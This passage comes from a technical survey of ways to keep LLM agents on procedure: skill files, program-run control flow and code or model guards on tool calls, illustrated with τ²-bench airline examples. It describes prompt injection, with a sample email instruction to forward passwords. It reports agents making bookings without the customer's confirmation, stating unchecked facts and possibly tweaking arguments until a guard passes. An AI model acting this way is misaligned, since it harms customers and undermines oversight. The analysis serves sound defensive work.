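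Forbidden actions were therefore impossible in this experiment, and Dennis and colleagues did not measure them. They also did not measure process compliance in the strict sense. Their published scoring prompt asks whether the agent moved through all the stages to a clear end, but it does not include the graph, so the judge had no list of steps to compare the conversation with. They ran each scenario only once per arm, so their results give no estimate of pass^k.

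Dennis and colleagues set limits of their own that are much narrower than the word "obsoletes" in their title. Their procedures and customers were synthetic, and real customers may behave differently. They expect that orchestration may still help in four situations:

- different steps need different models
- the agent works with databases or other external systems
- the task has no procedure known in advance
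- the model is too weak to follow the instructions without help

They also found that the in-prompt design cost more per conversation, because every call includes the whole procedure.

The experiment is a good reason to try the prompt before building a graph of model calls when an agent only advises customers, for example by explaining which fares allow changes. It is much weaker evidence for doing so when the agent changes bookings, one of the cases Dennis and colleagues leave open.

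### Instruction and skill files in coding agents

Coding agents do change things outside the conversation, and their makers have adopted a version of the in-prompt design. A developer writes instructions in a text file and stores it with the code. Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads `CLAUDE.md`. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), Copilot's agent reads both, as well as `GEMINI.md`. These files typically contain the commands that build and test the project, naming conventions, and rules such as "run the linter before opening a pull request" (a linter checks code for common mistakes).

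OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex assembles these instructions when it starts:

1. It reads the developer's personal file, which applies to every project.
2. It goes from the top folder of the project down to the folder in which the developer is working, and takes at most one file from each.
3. It joins the files in that order and stops adding more once they reach a size limit, 32 KiB by default.

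Folder-specific instructions are supposed to override general ones, but only because they appear later in the text. No code resolves the conflict. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Claude Code sends the text of `CLAUDE.md` as a user message immediately after the system prompt, not as part of it. Developers who want an instruction in the system prompt have to add it with a command-line option each time they start the agent.

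For procedures with several steps, OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend using a skill, which is a folder containing a file named `SKILL.md` and sometimes scripts or reference documents. `SKILL.md` contains a short description and the instructions. OpenAI's *Customization* describes a skill for saving changes to a project's history, which tells the agent to group the changes by purpose and save each group separately. Claude Code comes with several skills for tasks such as reviewing code and finding bugs. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, these skills give the model detailed instructions and "let it orchestrate the work using its tools".

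At the start, the agent receives only each skill's name and description, which Anthropic places in the system prompt. It loads a skill's full instructions when the user asks for the skill or the model judges that the task calls for it. A project can therefore have dozens of procedures while the model's input contains the full text of only one or two.

In a 2024 tutorial, OpenAI warned that a routine covering too many tasks may start to work poorly, and suggested splitting it into several smaller ones. To switch routines, the model calls a function such as `transfer_to_refunds`, and the program replaces the current instructions and tools with those of the refund routine while keeping the conversation. OpenAI's later guidance, *Orchestration and handoffs*, recommends starting with one agent where possible, because splitting the work too early adds prompts and records to manage without necessarily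 improving the result.

The argument for this design rests partly on the model always having the whole procedure in its context, which loading on demand doesn't guarantee. In Dennis and colleagues' experiment, every call included the full graph. In Claude Code, a skill enters the conversation once, as a message. When a session becomes too long, the program replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and reattaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, starting with the most recently used, up to 25,000 tokens in total. The model may therefore lose the end of a long procedure, or all of one it began hours earlier if more recently used skills fill the total.

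Studies of these files have found smaller benefits than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested coding agents on real issues from software projects, with instruction files written either by a model or by the projects' developers. The files increased the cost and did not generally raise the share of tasks solved, even though the agents followed the instructions well. General descriptions of the project, which model providers recommend including, did not help.

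Skills seem to help in some settings and do harm in others. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) tested 31 public web development skills on 1,000 tasks, and used irrelevant text of the same length as a control to separate the effect of a skill's content from that of a longer prompt. Skills that worked well with one model often did not with another. Within the helpful skills, rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples. According to *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a skill is useful when it supplies a procedure missing from the agent's default behaviour, and can interfere when its templates override the task's instructions.

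A model cannot reliably guess which fares a particular airline allows customers to change, which may explain why GPT-4o's success rate fell sharply when Yao and colleagues deleted the airline's policy from its prompt. A coding model, by contrast, has usually learned how to run tests and fix bugs without instructions in the prompt, so the weak results for coding files are not strong evidence against writing a company's own procedures in a prompt.

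Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as "context, not enforced configuration" and says the model may not follow it strictly. One of Anthropic's sample skills deploys an application in four steps: run the tests, build the application, push it to the server, and verify that it works. A setting in the skill's file prevents the model from starting the skill on its own, so a person has to decide when to deploy. But the order of the steps is only a written instruction, so once the skill has started, nothing in the file stops the model from pushing the application after a failed test.

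Anthropic tells developers to write a hook for anything that must happen at a fixed point. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs at that point regardless of what the model decides. OpenAI recommends pairing `AGENTS.md` with linters and checks that run automatically before each change is saved.

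## The case for letting a program run the steps

A script for the four-step deployment procedure could not push the application after a failed test, because the line that pushes it would run only if the tests passed. *LLM-as-Code* builds a general argument on this property. Looping, branching and ordering have exact meanings, and a programming language carries them out exactly. A model is useful for tasks with no single correct output, such as summarizing a page or judging whether an answer is clear. Most agent frameworks give both kinds of work to the model, so it samples decisions that code could have made with certainty.

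The paper's example is an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarize each one and write a report. If a model runs the loop, it chooses what to do after every page, so it can fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or start the report too early. As a program, the task looks like this:

```python
summaries = []
for url in urls:                         # eight addresses
    page = fetch(url)
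    summaries.append(summarize(page))    # model call
report = write_report(summaries)         # model call
```

The loop visits each address once, whatever the model outputs. A better prompt or a stronger model makes skipped pages rarer but can't rule them out. The guarantee covers only the loop, though. If the fifth address returns an error message, the program summarizes that message unless the developer wrote a check for it.

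In a short essay from May 2026, *agents need control flow, not more prompts*, the blogger brian compares prompting to a programming language where statements are suggestions and functions report success while making things up. brian thinks a developer who resorts to writing "DO NOT SKIP" has reached the limit of prompting. Software scales because a developer can understand one function without reading the whole program, which chains of prompts don't allow. But brian calls control flow "only half the battle", since an agent that never checks for errors reaches the wrong conclusion faster.

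In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to operations work at the technology company Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as source code, called a blueprint, and an engine runs it. In their example, a Java server runs out of memory. If a memory reading exceeds 0.9, the blueprint collects a heap dump (a copy of the program's memory). The model then explains what the dump contains, but does not decide whether to collect one.

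### Calling a model like a function

In the reference implementation of *LLM-as-Code*, a model call looks like an ordinary Python function. The developer declares the inputs, the type of the result and a short description, and leaves the body empty. When the program calls the function, the runtime builds a prompt from these, sends it to the model and converts the reply to the declared type. The airline's confirmation step might become:

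```python
@agentic
def read_reply(offer: str, reply: str) -> Literal["yes", "no", "unclear"]:
    """Did the customer accept this exact offer?"""
```

The code now has only three cases to handle. If the model's output fits none of them, the call fails, and the program can retry it, send it to a stronger model or pass the conversation to a person. The type controls only the form of the answer, so the model can still return "yes" for a customer who wrote "yes, if it's free".

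Many procedures also have to repeat earlier steps, and a state machine handles this well. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states, with rules for moving between them. In StateFlow, Wu and colleagues built one for answering questions from a database. It starts by listing the tables, then moves through states for examining them, writing a query and verifying the result. If the database returns an error, code moves the run to an error state. The model receives only a short instruction for the current state.

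With GPT-3.5, StateFlow answered 64% of the questions correctly. ReAct, a style of prompting in which the model writes a thought before each action, reached 51% at almost five times the cost. Wu and colleagues rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow the state machine's workflow, which raised its score to 58%. So about half of StateFlow's gain over ReAct came from describing a better procedure, which a developer can do in a prompt. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompt did slightly worse than the original (58% against 60%), while StateFlow reached 69%. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

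Current frameworks differ in how developers write such a graph, but according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), they all build it from steps, connections that carry data and control, and shared state. Because the developer fixes the graph in advance, a tool can extract it from the source code without running the agent. This is only partly possible with *LLM-as-Code*, because its functions can call further functions depending on what the model returns, so the full graph exists only once the program has run.

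### Context that grows with call depth

When a model runs the loop, it needs the history of the task to work out which step comes next, so its input grows with every step. Suppose each of the eight pages is 5,000 tokens long and each summary is 200. If every page stays in the conversation, the model has 40,000 tokens of pages in its input when it summarizes the last one. If a program runs the loop instead, each summarizing call receives one page, and the call that writes the report receives 1,600 tokens of summaries.

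*LLM-as-Code* turns this into a general rule. A running call receives the context of the function that called it, the function that called that one, and so on. When a call returns, its caller keeps only a short summary of the result. The length of the input then depends mainly on how deeply the calls are nested rather than on how many steps have run. Each finished call still adds a summary, so a loop over 10,000 pages would collect two million tokens of summaries unless the program condensed them along the way.

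A summary can leave out something a later step needs. Dennis and colleagues blamed this kind of loss when their orchestrated insurance agent asked David Garcia for information he had already given. Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, reduce this risk by keeping the full record in files. Their agent builds engineering simulations, for example of how a structure bends under load. At each move between states, the program rebuilds the model's input from the files, and the model can look up anything else it needs. The input stayed within bounds in all 18 test runs, 16 of which passed.

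### Compounding errors

The most common argument for programmed control is that small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99% per step, a 50-step run succeeds about 61% of the time:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

*LLM-as-Code* concludes that a stronger model only delays the problem. But the formula assumes that nothing ever corrects a mistake. If checks catch and repair nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the result is very different:

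0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

The argument therefore depends on errors going undetected and on procedures being long. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a five-step flight change would succeed about 95% of the time, even without checks.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that the formula's other assumption, that every step is equally reliable and independent of the rest, fails in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation history, the models made more mistakes later, so p^t is too optimistic for these models.

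Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432. Both models date from 2025. A loop of simple, repetitive steps is therefore easier for a current reasoning model than the eight-page example suggests, although a model that does well on average can still fail on a particular run.

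Errors also tend to cluster on a few hard steps (*LEAD*, 2026). If 49 of 50 steps never fail and the other succeeds 61% of the time, the run is about as reliable as one with a 1% error rate at every step, but a developer can prevent most of the failures with a single check on the hard step.

The strongest demonstration that correction can beat compounding comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their program asks for one move at a time and samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors produce the same wrong answer, the correct move wins the vote with probability

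1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one vote in a million goes wrong, so the program would solve the puzzle only about a third of the time. With k = 4, it would solve it about 99% of the time. In the experiment, the program completed every move without an error.

Voting works here because the steps are known in advance and the right move is the model's most likely answer. Voting would not help an airline whose model consistently misreads a fare rule, because the wrong answer would win every vote. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this condition.

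The calculation also shows how much reliability improves when a program controls the order of the steps. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from choosing the wrong next step and half from doing the right step badly. Code removes the first half, so 50 steps succeed about 78% of the time (0.995^50). To reach 95%, the developer also has to check the work inside the steps. A program makes this easier because code can test the value each step returns before going on. MarkovSim's simulation agent, for example, tries each change on a temporary copy of the model and saves the change only after checking that the software accepted it and that the physics match the plan.

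Without checks in code, according to brian, someone has to watch the agent, audit everything afterwards or simply trust the output.

### A computer-use agent with 15 steps

*LLM-as-Code* reports its main experimental result on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate real desktop software. The paper's agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs its loop in code and has at most 15 steps per task. Its reported success rate is 86.8%, compared with 80.4% for the best public leaderboard entry the paper lists, which has up to 100 steps.

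The two figures are not directly comparable. The 86.8% covers only the three benchmark areas that the agent targets: Chrome, tasks that span several applications, and the operating system. The leaderboard's overall scores cannot be averages of those three areas, weighted the same way for every model, because Kimi K2.6 scores below Claude Sonnet 4.6 in each area but above it overall. Comparing scores area by area avoids this problem.

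| Area | Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 100 steps | Best leaderboard entry listed | *LLM-as-Code* agent, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 78.5% | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 65.7% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 95.8% | 100% |

The agent is well ahead in two areas and slightly ahead in the third, and the first column uses the same model. However, the leaderboard entry also has a different harness, the software around the model. Harnesses can differ in how they describe the screen, which actions they offer and what their prompts contain, and a single step in one may do the work of several in another. The developers also built their agent specifically for these areas.

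Any of these differences could account for part of the gain. To measure the effect of control flow, the researchers would have to keep their own tools and prompts and let the model run the loop, and the paper reports no such test. The OSWorld result is therefore good evidence that a program-run agent can be competitive at this work, but weak evidence that program control caused the gain. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* varies only execution control, though on a different kind of task.

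### Travel plans and crash reports

Qiu and colleagues tested their blueprints on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. A plan must satisfy hard constraints, such as the traveller's budget, and commonsense ones, such as ending in the city where the trip began. They mainly compare the blueprints with a system built at Google Cloud and described in *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). That system uses separate model calls to list the constraints, write a plan and check it.

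With Claude Sonnet 4 in both systems, the blueprint passed 35.56% of tasks and ATLAS passed 18.00%. The blueprint results probably come from the benchmark's 180-task validation set, although Qiu and colleagues present the comparison as being on the 1,000 test tasks. A pass rate of 35.56% is 64 tasks out of 180, and no whole number of tasks out of 1,000 gives that percentage. The same is true of Qiu and colleagues' two other pass rates in the table below. Choi and colleagues report results for ATLAS on both sets.

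| Share of plans that satisfy | Blueprint | ATLAS, 1,000 test tasks | ATLAS, 180 validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| every commonsense constraint | 54.44% | 31.00% | 37.78% |
| every hard constraint | 38.89% | 42.00% | 38.89% |
| all constraints | 35.56% | 18.00% | 23.33% |

The blueprint's lead shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 12 on the validation set, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The whole advantage comes from the commonsense constraints, on which Qiu and colleagues concentrated their code. The two systems do equally well on hard constraints.

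Even so, 82 of the blueprint's 180 plans broke at least one commonsense constraint. Qiu and colleagues count only 11 commonsense violations in total, so their count must be incomplete. They describe the checks in their code as impossible to bypass, but a check can only reject a bad plan, and something else has to produce a good one. The program delivered a plan for every request, even when the plan broke a constraint.

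To test whether the blueprint did better only because its developers had written down more rules, Qiu and colleagues put all 13 of its constraints into the other systems' prompts and ran them on 100 tasks. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the blueprint 37.2. The blueprint's higher score supports their argument that enforcing a rule works better than stating it, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. They define the score as the average share of constraints satisfied. By that definition, their main results imply about 71 for the blueprint and 64 for ATLAS, far above the scores they report.

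Having a model check the plans also helped. When Choi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one round of checking and revising raised the pass rate on the validation set from 20.6% to 29.4%. Further rounds added little, because many of the remaining plans failed for lack of information. Letting the system search again raised the rate to 44.4%. It is therefore optimistic to assume that nine in ten errors will be repaired in a task like this one, where some errors cannot be repaired with the information at hand.

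The blueprint's lead was smaller on two text-based games. It completed 130 of 134 household tasks and 17 of 30 science experiments, while a ReAct agent completed 122 and 13. Both agents failed experiments that required discovering something, such as how a trait is inherited. Qiu and colleagues accept this limit and say the benefit of their design depends on how well defined the procedure is.

They also describe two systems in daily use at Alibaba. The first investigates Java servers that run out of memory. Collecting a heap dump pauses the server, so the program doesn't collect one until the server has stopped receiving customer traffic. Before the program had this check, dumps on busy servers caused about six incidents a quarter, and afterwards there were none. The second system investigates crashes in an Android app. If the program cannot match a crash to a file in the source code, it passes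 the case to a person instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible. The share of false reports fell from about 30% to 8%.

These are before-and-after figures from the company's own operations, and other things may have changed at the same time. Qiu and colleagues also removed individual checks in controlled runs. With one check removed, the model received an empty file and reported a memory leak that did not exist.

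### Writing the program before reading the data

A blueprint needs an expert who knows the procedure in advance. A personal assistant gets a different request each time, so nobody can write its program beforehand. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which has a model write a new program for each request. CaMeL is designed to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

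Suppose a user asks an assistant to send her husband the itinerary from her latest airline email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows.

1. One model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the itinerary, send it to the husband's address.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the itinerary, it calls a second model, which reads the email but cannot use any tools.
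3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before it sends anything, it checks whether the security policy allows that data to go to that recipient.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent can't carry it out, because the program has no step for that and the model that reads the email can't add one. An attacker can still put a false departure time in the itinerary, because the program has to take the time from the email.

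On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, an agent protected by CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the same kind of agent without it. Some requests don't suit the design at all. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the necessary steps depend on text that the planning model never receives.

The first model can also write the wrong program. *LLM-as-Code* raises this objection to all systems in which a model plans first and a program executes the plan, because the program will carry out a bad plan as written. CaMeL sets the plan before an attacker can influence it, but the plan can still be wrong.

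### Errors that code leaves in place

An expert's program can also follow the right path and still get a wrong result. Wu and colleagues examined the household tasks that StateFlow failed and found that fifteen runs ended in the state for finding an object. The program had correctly put the model in that state each time, but the model imagined the object in the wrong place, picked up the wrong thing or went back and forth between the same locations.

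*LLM-as-Code* allows branches that a model decides, and these can also go wrong, as the routing calls did in Dennis and colleagues' insurance conversations. Even a perfect routing call would not solve the program's lack of flexibility when a request fits none of its stages.

Alibaba's two systems limit the damage by not letting the model take any action. Each incident involves two model calls, which only explain the problem and suggest a fix. An engineer reviews every draft report before anyone acts on it.

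## The case for checking each action in code

Alibaba has a person review everything its agent produces, but an airline cannot do this if customers expect the agent to change a booking during the conversation. The argument for action guards is that most of what the agent says is easy to correct, while a wrong tool call changes a booking. A developer can therefore let the model plan and converse freely, and check each action before it runs.

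A check is easy to place because every tool call already passes through the program that runs it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds a guard to the τ²-bench airline domain by replacing the one method that receives the agent's tool calls. The new method checks each call that would change the database against a set of rules and the database's current state. If the call breaks a rule, the model receives an ordinary tool error and can try something else. The model needs no retraining, and a developer can switch to a different model without rewriting the guard.

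Agents break policy often enough for such a check to matter. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model acting as judge found that 9.7% of unguarded τ²-bench runs included at least one executed call that violated the policy.

### Reference monitors and enforceable policies

The idea comes from computer security, and Kang and colleagues trace it to two works. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, described a reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use files and other resources. The monitor must check every attempt, the program must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to test thoroughly. If it meets these conditions, nobody has to trust the program. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats an LLM the same way, as an untrusted component that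 may attempt any action for any reason.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) concludes that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop it before a bad one can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an identifiable step, which the monitor can recognise from what has happened so far. "Never change a basic economy flight" meets this condition. "Every customer entitled to a change eventually gets one" does not, because an agent that has not made the change yet could still make it later. Computer scientists call the first rule a safety property and the second a liveness property.

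### What the check reads and who decides

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how ToolGuard turns a policy document into code, with a separate check for each tool.

1. A model assigns each rule in the policy to the tools it governs. The 24-hour cancellation rule, for example, goes to `cancel_reservation`.
2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with the rule and requests that violate it.
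3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes a Python function to pass them. It revises the function until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
4. When the agent is running, the function executes just before the tool. If the check fails, the agent receives an error and can revise its plan.

A domain expert can review the list of rules after the first two steps and the code after the third. The final check doesn't use a model, so the same call on the same data always gets the same verdict. Langflow, a tool for building agent workflows, offers ToolGuard as a component that generates the code from plain-language policies, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

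Developers can also write the rules themselves. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For the flight change, it might look like this in loose notation:

```text
when:  the agent proposes update_reservation_flights
if:    the fare is basic economy and the flights would change
then:  block the call
```

Instead of blocking a large bank transfer, a rule can require the user's confirmation or make the agent re-examine what it has done.

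*Progent* (2025) applies the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its current task requires. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, so an agent helping with one booking could be limited to that reservation ID. A model can write these rules for each request and update them as the task proceeds. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious instructions in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules when it updates them.

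Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, express the policy as logical formulas and check each call with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. For instance, the airline's policy allows at most one travel certificate per booking, so a call that lists two contradicts the formulas and fails the check. According to Yu and colleagues, a person guides the translation of the policy into formulas in this approach, with help from a model.

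Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, also takes account of what happened before the call. (Kang and colleagues refer to it by an earlier name, PCAS.) FORGE records messages, tool calls and results as events, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. One of them, adapted to the airline, would be:

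```text
Deny(a) :- FlightChange(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This blocks action `a` if it is a flight change and the record contains no approval for it. The links matter most for rules about where information came from. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing hidden instructions, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outsider. Even if emailing outsiders is generally acceptable, FORGE blocks this email because it depends on both an untrusted source and a confidential one. It would also block the email if the agent had summarised the two files and sent the summary. CaMeL also tracks where values come from, but it fixes the plan before any model reads the data.

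FORGE needs a signal that an approval exists. According to *PolicyGuard*, the published airline rules search the messages for listed keywords, so they miss the approval when a customer agrees in other words.

*PolicyGuard* itself gives the whole decision to a model. Before each mutating call, a second model receives the proposed call, the policy, the conversation and a checklist for that tool, generated in advance from the policy by other model calls. It marks each item as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent up to three sentences on what is missing and what to do next. This guard can recognise consent in any wording, but its verdict is also a model output and can be wrong.

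### A fuller guard for the flight change

The earlier guard sketch used facts recorded during the conversation. The version below looks up the airline's data when the agent proposes the change, and it adds the policy's rules on routes, cabins and payment. If a lookup fails, the call does not run.

```python
def guard_flight_change(call, session, db, conversation):
    booking = db.reservation(call.reservation_id)
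    profile = db.user(session.user_id)

    # Decided from the airline's records
    if booking.user_id != session.user_id:
        return block("This booking belongs to another customer.")
    if call.flights != booking.flights:
        if booking.cabin == "basic_economy":
            return block("This fare does not allow flight changes.")
        if route(call.flights) != route(booking.flights):
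            return block("The new flights must keep the same route.")
    if call.cabin != booking.cabin and any_flown(booking):
        return block("The cabin cannot change after a flight is flown.")
    if call.payment_id not in cards(profile):
        return block("Use a credit card or gift card in the profile.")

    # Decided by a model that reads the conversation
    if not model_judges("The customer agreed to exactly this change",
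                        call, conversation):
        return block("List the new flights and price and ask for a yes.")
    return allow
```

Code can check every condition up to and including the payment method, because the answers are in the airline's database, but the last condition, the customer's consent, depends on the conversation. "Yes, go ahead" counts as consent unless the customer wrote it before the agent switched to a more expensive flight.

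A guard that receives only the call cannot make this distinction. The same call can follow a conversation in which the customer agreed and one in which she did not, so any fixed verdict is wrong in one case. If customers have confirmed 90% of such calls, a guard that allows them all is wrong 10% of the time, and one that blocks them all is wrong 90%. *PolicyGuard* proves a general version of this. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the full history. A guard that estimates p from the call alone has an extra expected squared error equal to the variance of p across the histories that lead to the same call. In this example, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

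*PolicyGuard* also classifies the 43 requirements in the airline policy. It finds that a guard given only the call's arguments can check 14 of them but not the other 29, about two-thirds of the policy, which need the conversation or an earlier lookup. By its labels, however, ten of the 29 need only a lookup, which code can perform itself, as ToolGuard's generated checks do. A code guard with access to the database can therefore decide 24 of the 43 requirements, or 56%. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation.

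Those 19 include some of the rules that agents break most often. Among the violations in τ²-bench runs, *LEANGUARD* counts 338 mutating calls made without the customer's confirmation and 313 that the policy prohibited even with confirmation.

Developers can sometimes record consent as data, so that no model has to interpret the customer's words. If the airline's app displays the proposed change with a "Confirm" button, the guard can check for a recorded click on that exact change. This doesn't work over the phone.

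### More correct refusals, fewer completed changes

Kang and colleagues compared an unguarded GPT 5.4 agent with the same agent under ToolGuard and under *PolicyGuard*. Of the 50 airline tasks, 24 require the agent to refuse a forbidden change and 26 require it to make a permitted one. They ran each task four times.

| | Average success, refusals | Average success, permitted changes | pass^4, refusals | pass^4, permitted changes |
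|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 43.3% | 75.0% | 19.2% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| *PolicyGuard* | 100% | 44.2% | 100% | 19.2% |

With ToolGuard, the agent handled ten more of the 96 refusal runs correctly but completed 23 fewer of the 104 runs with a permitted change. This is why its average success over all tasks fell.

Its pass^4 nevertheless rose, because pass^4 counts only tasks solved on all four attempts, and it solved three more refusal tasks on all four. All three versions solved five of the 26 permitted tasks on every attempt, for 20 successful runs each. The unguarded agent had another 25 successes on tasks it solved only some of the time, while the agent with ToolGuard had two, but losing these occasional successes did not affect pass^4.

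The immediate cause is that ToolGuard blocked most of the changes the agent proposed. *PolicyGuard* reports that 173 of 234 were blocked, and that 161 of those blocks came in tasks where a change was permitted. Some of the 161 were probably correct, since an agent can propose the wrong flight even when the customer is entitled to a change. But with *PolicyGuard*'s own checker, which blocked 95 calls in the same tasks, the agent completed as many permitted changes as it did without a guard.

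One explanation for the difference is that errors in ToolGuard's generated code made some permitted changes impossible. Results with a stronger agent support this. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 13 of the 26 permitted tasks on every attempt. With the same ToolGuard checks, it solved five, as GPT 5.4 did, and completed 21 of the 104 runs to GPT 5.4's 22. Because two agents of such different ability got nearly identical results, the guard was probably determining which changes went through. Averaged over all tasks, the guard lowered Sonnet's success rate by 23 percentage points and GPT 5.4's by only 6.5, because Sonnet had more successes to lose.

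Zwerdling and colleagues had already seen errors of this kind. They tested generated guards on 61 hand-written cases, and the best model's guards passed 82% on average. The guards failed more often on requests that complied with the policy than on requests that violated it. The researchers attributed this to faulty code that stopped a guard before it finished running. That test used GPT-4.1, while the guards in the later comparison came from GPT 5.4, so the error rates may differ.

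The other explanation is that the agent did not learn enough from a blocked action to recover. ToolGuard returns a fixed error message, and according to *PolicyGuard* the agent tended to retry blindly. ToolGuard added 5.8 conversational turns to an average permitted task, while *PolicyGuard*, which names the missing step, added 3.8. In these tasks, 38.5% of the changes that went through with ToolGuard had skipped a required lookup, compared with 33.8% without a guard. Some retries may have altered the arguments until the check passed. Pairing ToolGuard's verdicts with *PolicyGuard*'s explanations would show how much each cause contributed.

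A model used as the checker can still block too many permitted actions. When *PolicyGuard*'s checker had the policy and the conversation but no checklist, the agent completed 26.0% of permitted changes. When the checker had the checklist but no policy text, and was told to block if any item was unmet, the agent completed 28.8%. Without the customer's and agent's messages, the checker scored 99.0% on refusals, but the agent completed no permitted changes in 104 runs.

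Code guards can also raise success. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's average success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. ToolGuard's losses are therefore evidence about one particular set of generated guards. A developer who writes a few checks by hand and tests them on permitted requests may avoid those losses.

*PolicyGuard*'s advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. With GPT 5.4, it raises pass^4 by 12 percentage points over the unguarded agent, with a 95% interval from 2 to 24. Its lead over ToolGuard is 6 points, with an interval from −4 to 16. *PolicyGuard*'s developers ran these comparisons themselves, but they included one useful control, in which GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed calls using the same policy and checklist. This raised pass^4 by only 4 points, so a separate checker seems to help more than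 an extra reminder.

### When a check on the final call comes too late

Even a guard that never makes a mistake can prevent only the actions it checks. Kang and colleagues state precisely when that is enough.

A procedure can be modeled as the set of all complete runs that comply with it. A partial run is valid if it can be continued into one of those complete runs. A first deviation is an agent action that makes a valid partial run invalid. D is the set of first deviations that can occur, and C is the set of those that the checker examines before they take effect.

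The theorem assumes an ideal checker, which allows an action exactly when the run would remain valid. An action that it blocks has no effect, and customer replies and tool results never break the procedure by themselves. Under these assumptions, the checker keeps every run valid if and only if

C = D

Full coverage is sufficient to keep a run valid after every step. A run starts out empty, which is valid, and by assumption a customer reply or tool result leaves it valid. An agent action either leaves it valid or is a first deviation, and the checker examines and blocks every first deviation.

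Full coverage is necessary. If the checker does not run before some possible first deviation, the agent can reach that point through valid steps, which the checker allows, and then take the bad step unchecked. A later check cannot repair the run, because a step is by definition a deviation only if no continuation could make the run compliant.

The proof is little more than the definitions written out, but developers can use it to ask whether an agent can break a procedure before the guard runs. The agent can't break most of the flight-change rules that early. If it hasn't yet checked the fare or asked for confirmation, it can still do so, and it breaks the rule only when it makes the change without those steps. A guard on `update_reservation_flights` runs when the agent tries to make that change.

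The airline policy also forbids the agent from giving information that did not come from the customer or a tool. A guard on the final call runs too late to enforce this rule, because the agent may already have given the information.

1. A customer gives her user ID and reservation ID, and asks whether she can fly on Friday instead of Thursday.
2. Without fetching the booking, the agent replies that her ticket allows changes.
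3. She cancels her hotel for Thursday night and chooses a Friday flight.
4. The agent fetches the booking, which is basic economy, and calls `update_reservation_flights` anyway.
5. The guard blocks the call.

The database is correct at the end, but the agent broke the procedure in step 2, when the guard wasn't running. Preventing this would take a check on the agent's messages as well as its tool calls.

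Such cases are common in telecom support, where Kang and colleagues classify 27 of the 50 requirements as dependent on order, compared with two of the 43 airline ones. The agent may make no mutating call while helping to repair a phone, because the customer operates the device. With *PolicyGuard*, GPT 5.4 reached the right outcome in 88 of 160 telecom runs, up from 79 without a guard. But the number of runs that also followed the required order fell from 28 to 21.

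### Wrong rules, false facts and unfinished work

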